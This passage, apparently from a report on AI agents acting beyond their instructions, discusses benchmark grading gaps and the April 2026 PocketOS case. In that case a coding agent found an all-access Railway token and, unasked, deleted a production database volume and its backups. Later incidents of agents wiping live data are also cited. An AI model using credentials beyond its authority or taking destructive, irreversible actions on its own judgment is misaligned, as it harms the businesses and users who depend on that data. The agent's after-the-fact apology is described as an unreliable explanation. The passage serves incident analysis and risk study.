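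Both grading methods have trouble detecting this omission. Straight after the run, the final state shows the setting the user asked for. The trace contains only the write the user authorised, and SABench's formula can't flag a missing write. It might even penalise an agent for restoring the old setting, because that write is unauthorised unless the task specification includes it. Weld and Etzioni's restore constraint expresses the requirement better, but somebody has to decide when the temporary period ends.

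### The deletion at PocketOS

Benchmarks use invented data, but in a widely reported case from April 2026, a coding agent deleted a real company's production database. The company, PocketOS, makes software for car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to April 24 and identifies the agent as Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6.

The most reliable account of the deletion comes from Railway, which hosted the database, because the company received the request and recovered the data. In that account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found an access token on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the customer's Railway account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to one project. The agent used it to send a command to delete a storage volume that held the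 production data.

Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website. Its API had no such delay, so the deletion took effect immediately. The deletion also extended to the backup records, which made the backups look unavailable. The command identified one volume by its ID and contained no reference to production or backups.

Railway has an interest in how people see the case, and it also uses the post to promote its own tools for agents. But Railway admits that its interface lacked a safeguard and that it made the broadest tokens the easiest to create, which makes its technical account more credible.

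Railway couldn't observe what the user had asked for, so that part of the account rests on PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, as reported in Farrant's *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task, hit a credential mismatch and decided on its own to fix it by deleting the volume. The outage lasted more than 30 hours. Crane first wrote that three months of reservations were gone, then confirmed that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), describes the recovery as apparently complete and says it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

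Many headlines were about the agent's written apology, which listed the rules it had broken. The apology is weak evidence of why the earlier call happened, because a model wrote it afterwards, when Crane asked for an explanation, and that explanation could be plausible but wrong. The request that reached Railway is much better evidence of what the agent did.

The well-documented PocketOS case shows that an agent working on an ordinary task can destroy live data without any attacker, if it finds a powerful enough token. Later reports suggest that newer models haven't ended the problem. In July, Antipov reported that Claude Opus 5 had wiped a working database after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. In September, 48,218 files were lost through a test mirror.

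These cases don't show how often agents write outside what was asked. Calculating a rate would also require the number of comparable tasks in which an agent had similar access and nothing went wrong, and no one has published that number. Three reports in six months could come from a thousand risky sessions or from a hundred million.

Incident counts from companies that sell agents, hosting or security products usually omit the total number of sessions. For example, OpenAI's Sottiaux described a handful of reports of unexpected deletions, with no number of sessions to compare them with. A company may also define an incident in whatever way suits its product. Such counts can help investigators find cases to examine, but they aren't useful as estimates of risk.

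Reports also overrepresent damage that is easy to notice. A missing database stops a business within minutes, and its founder writes about it. If an agent replaces a vendor's new account number with the old one, the vendor may complain about a late payment weeks later, and nobody may ever trace the error to the agent.
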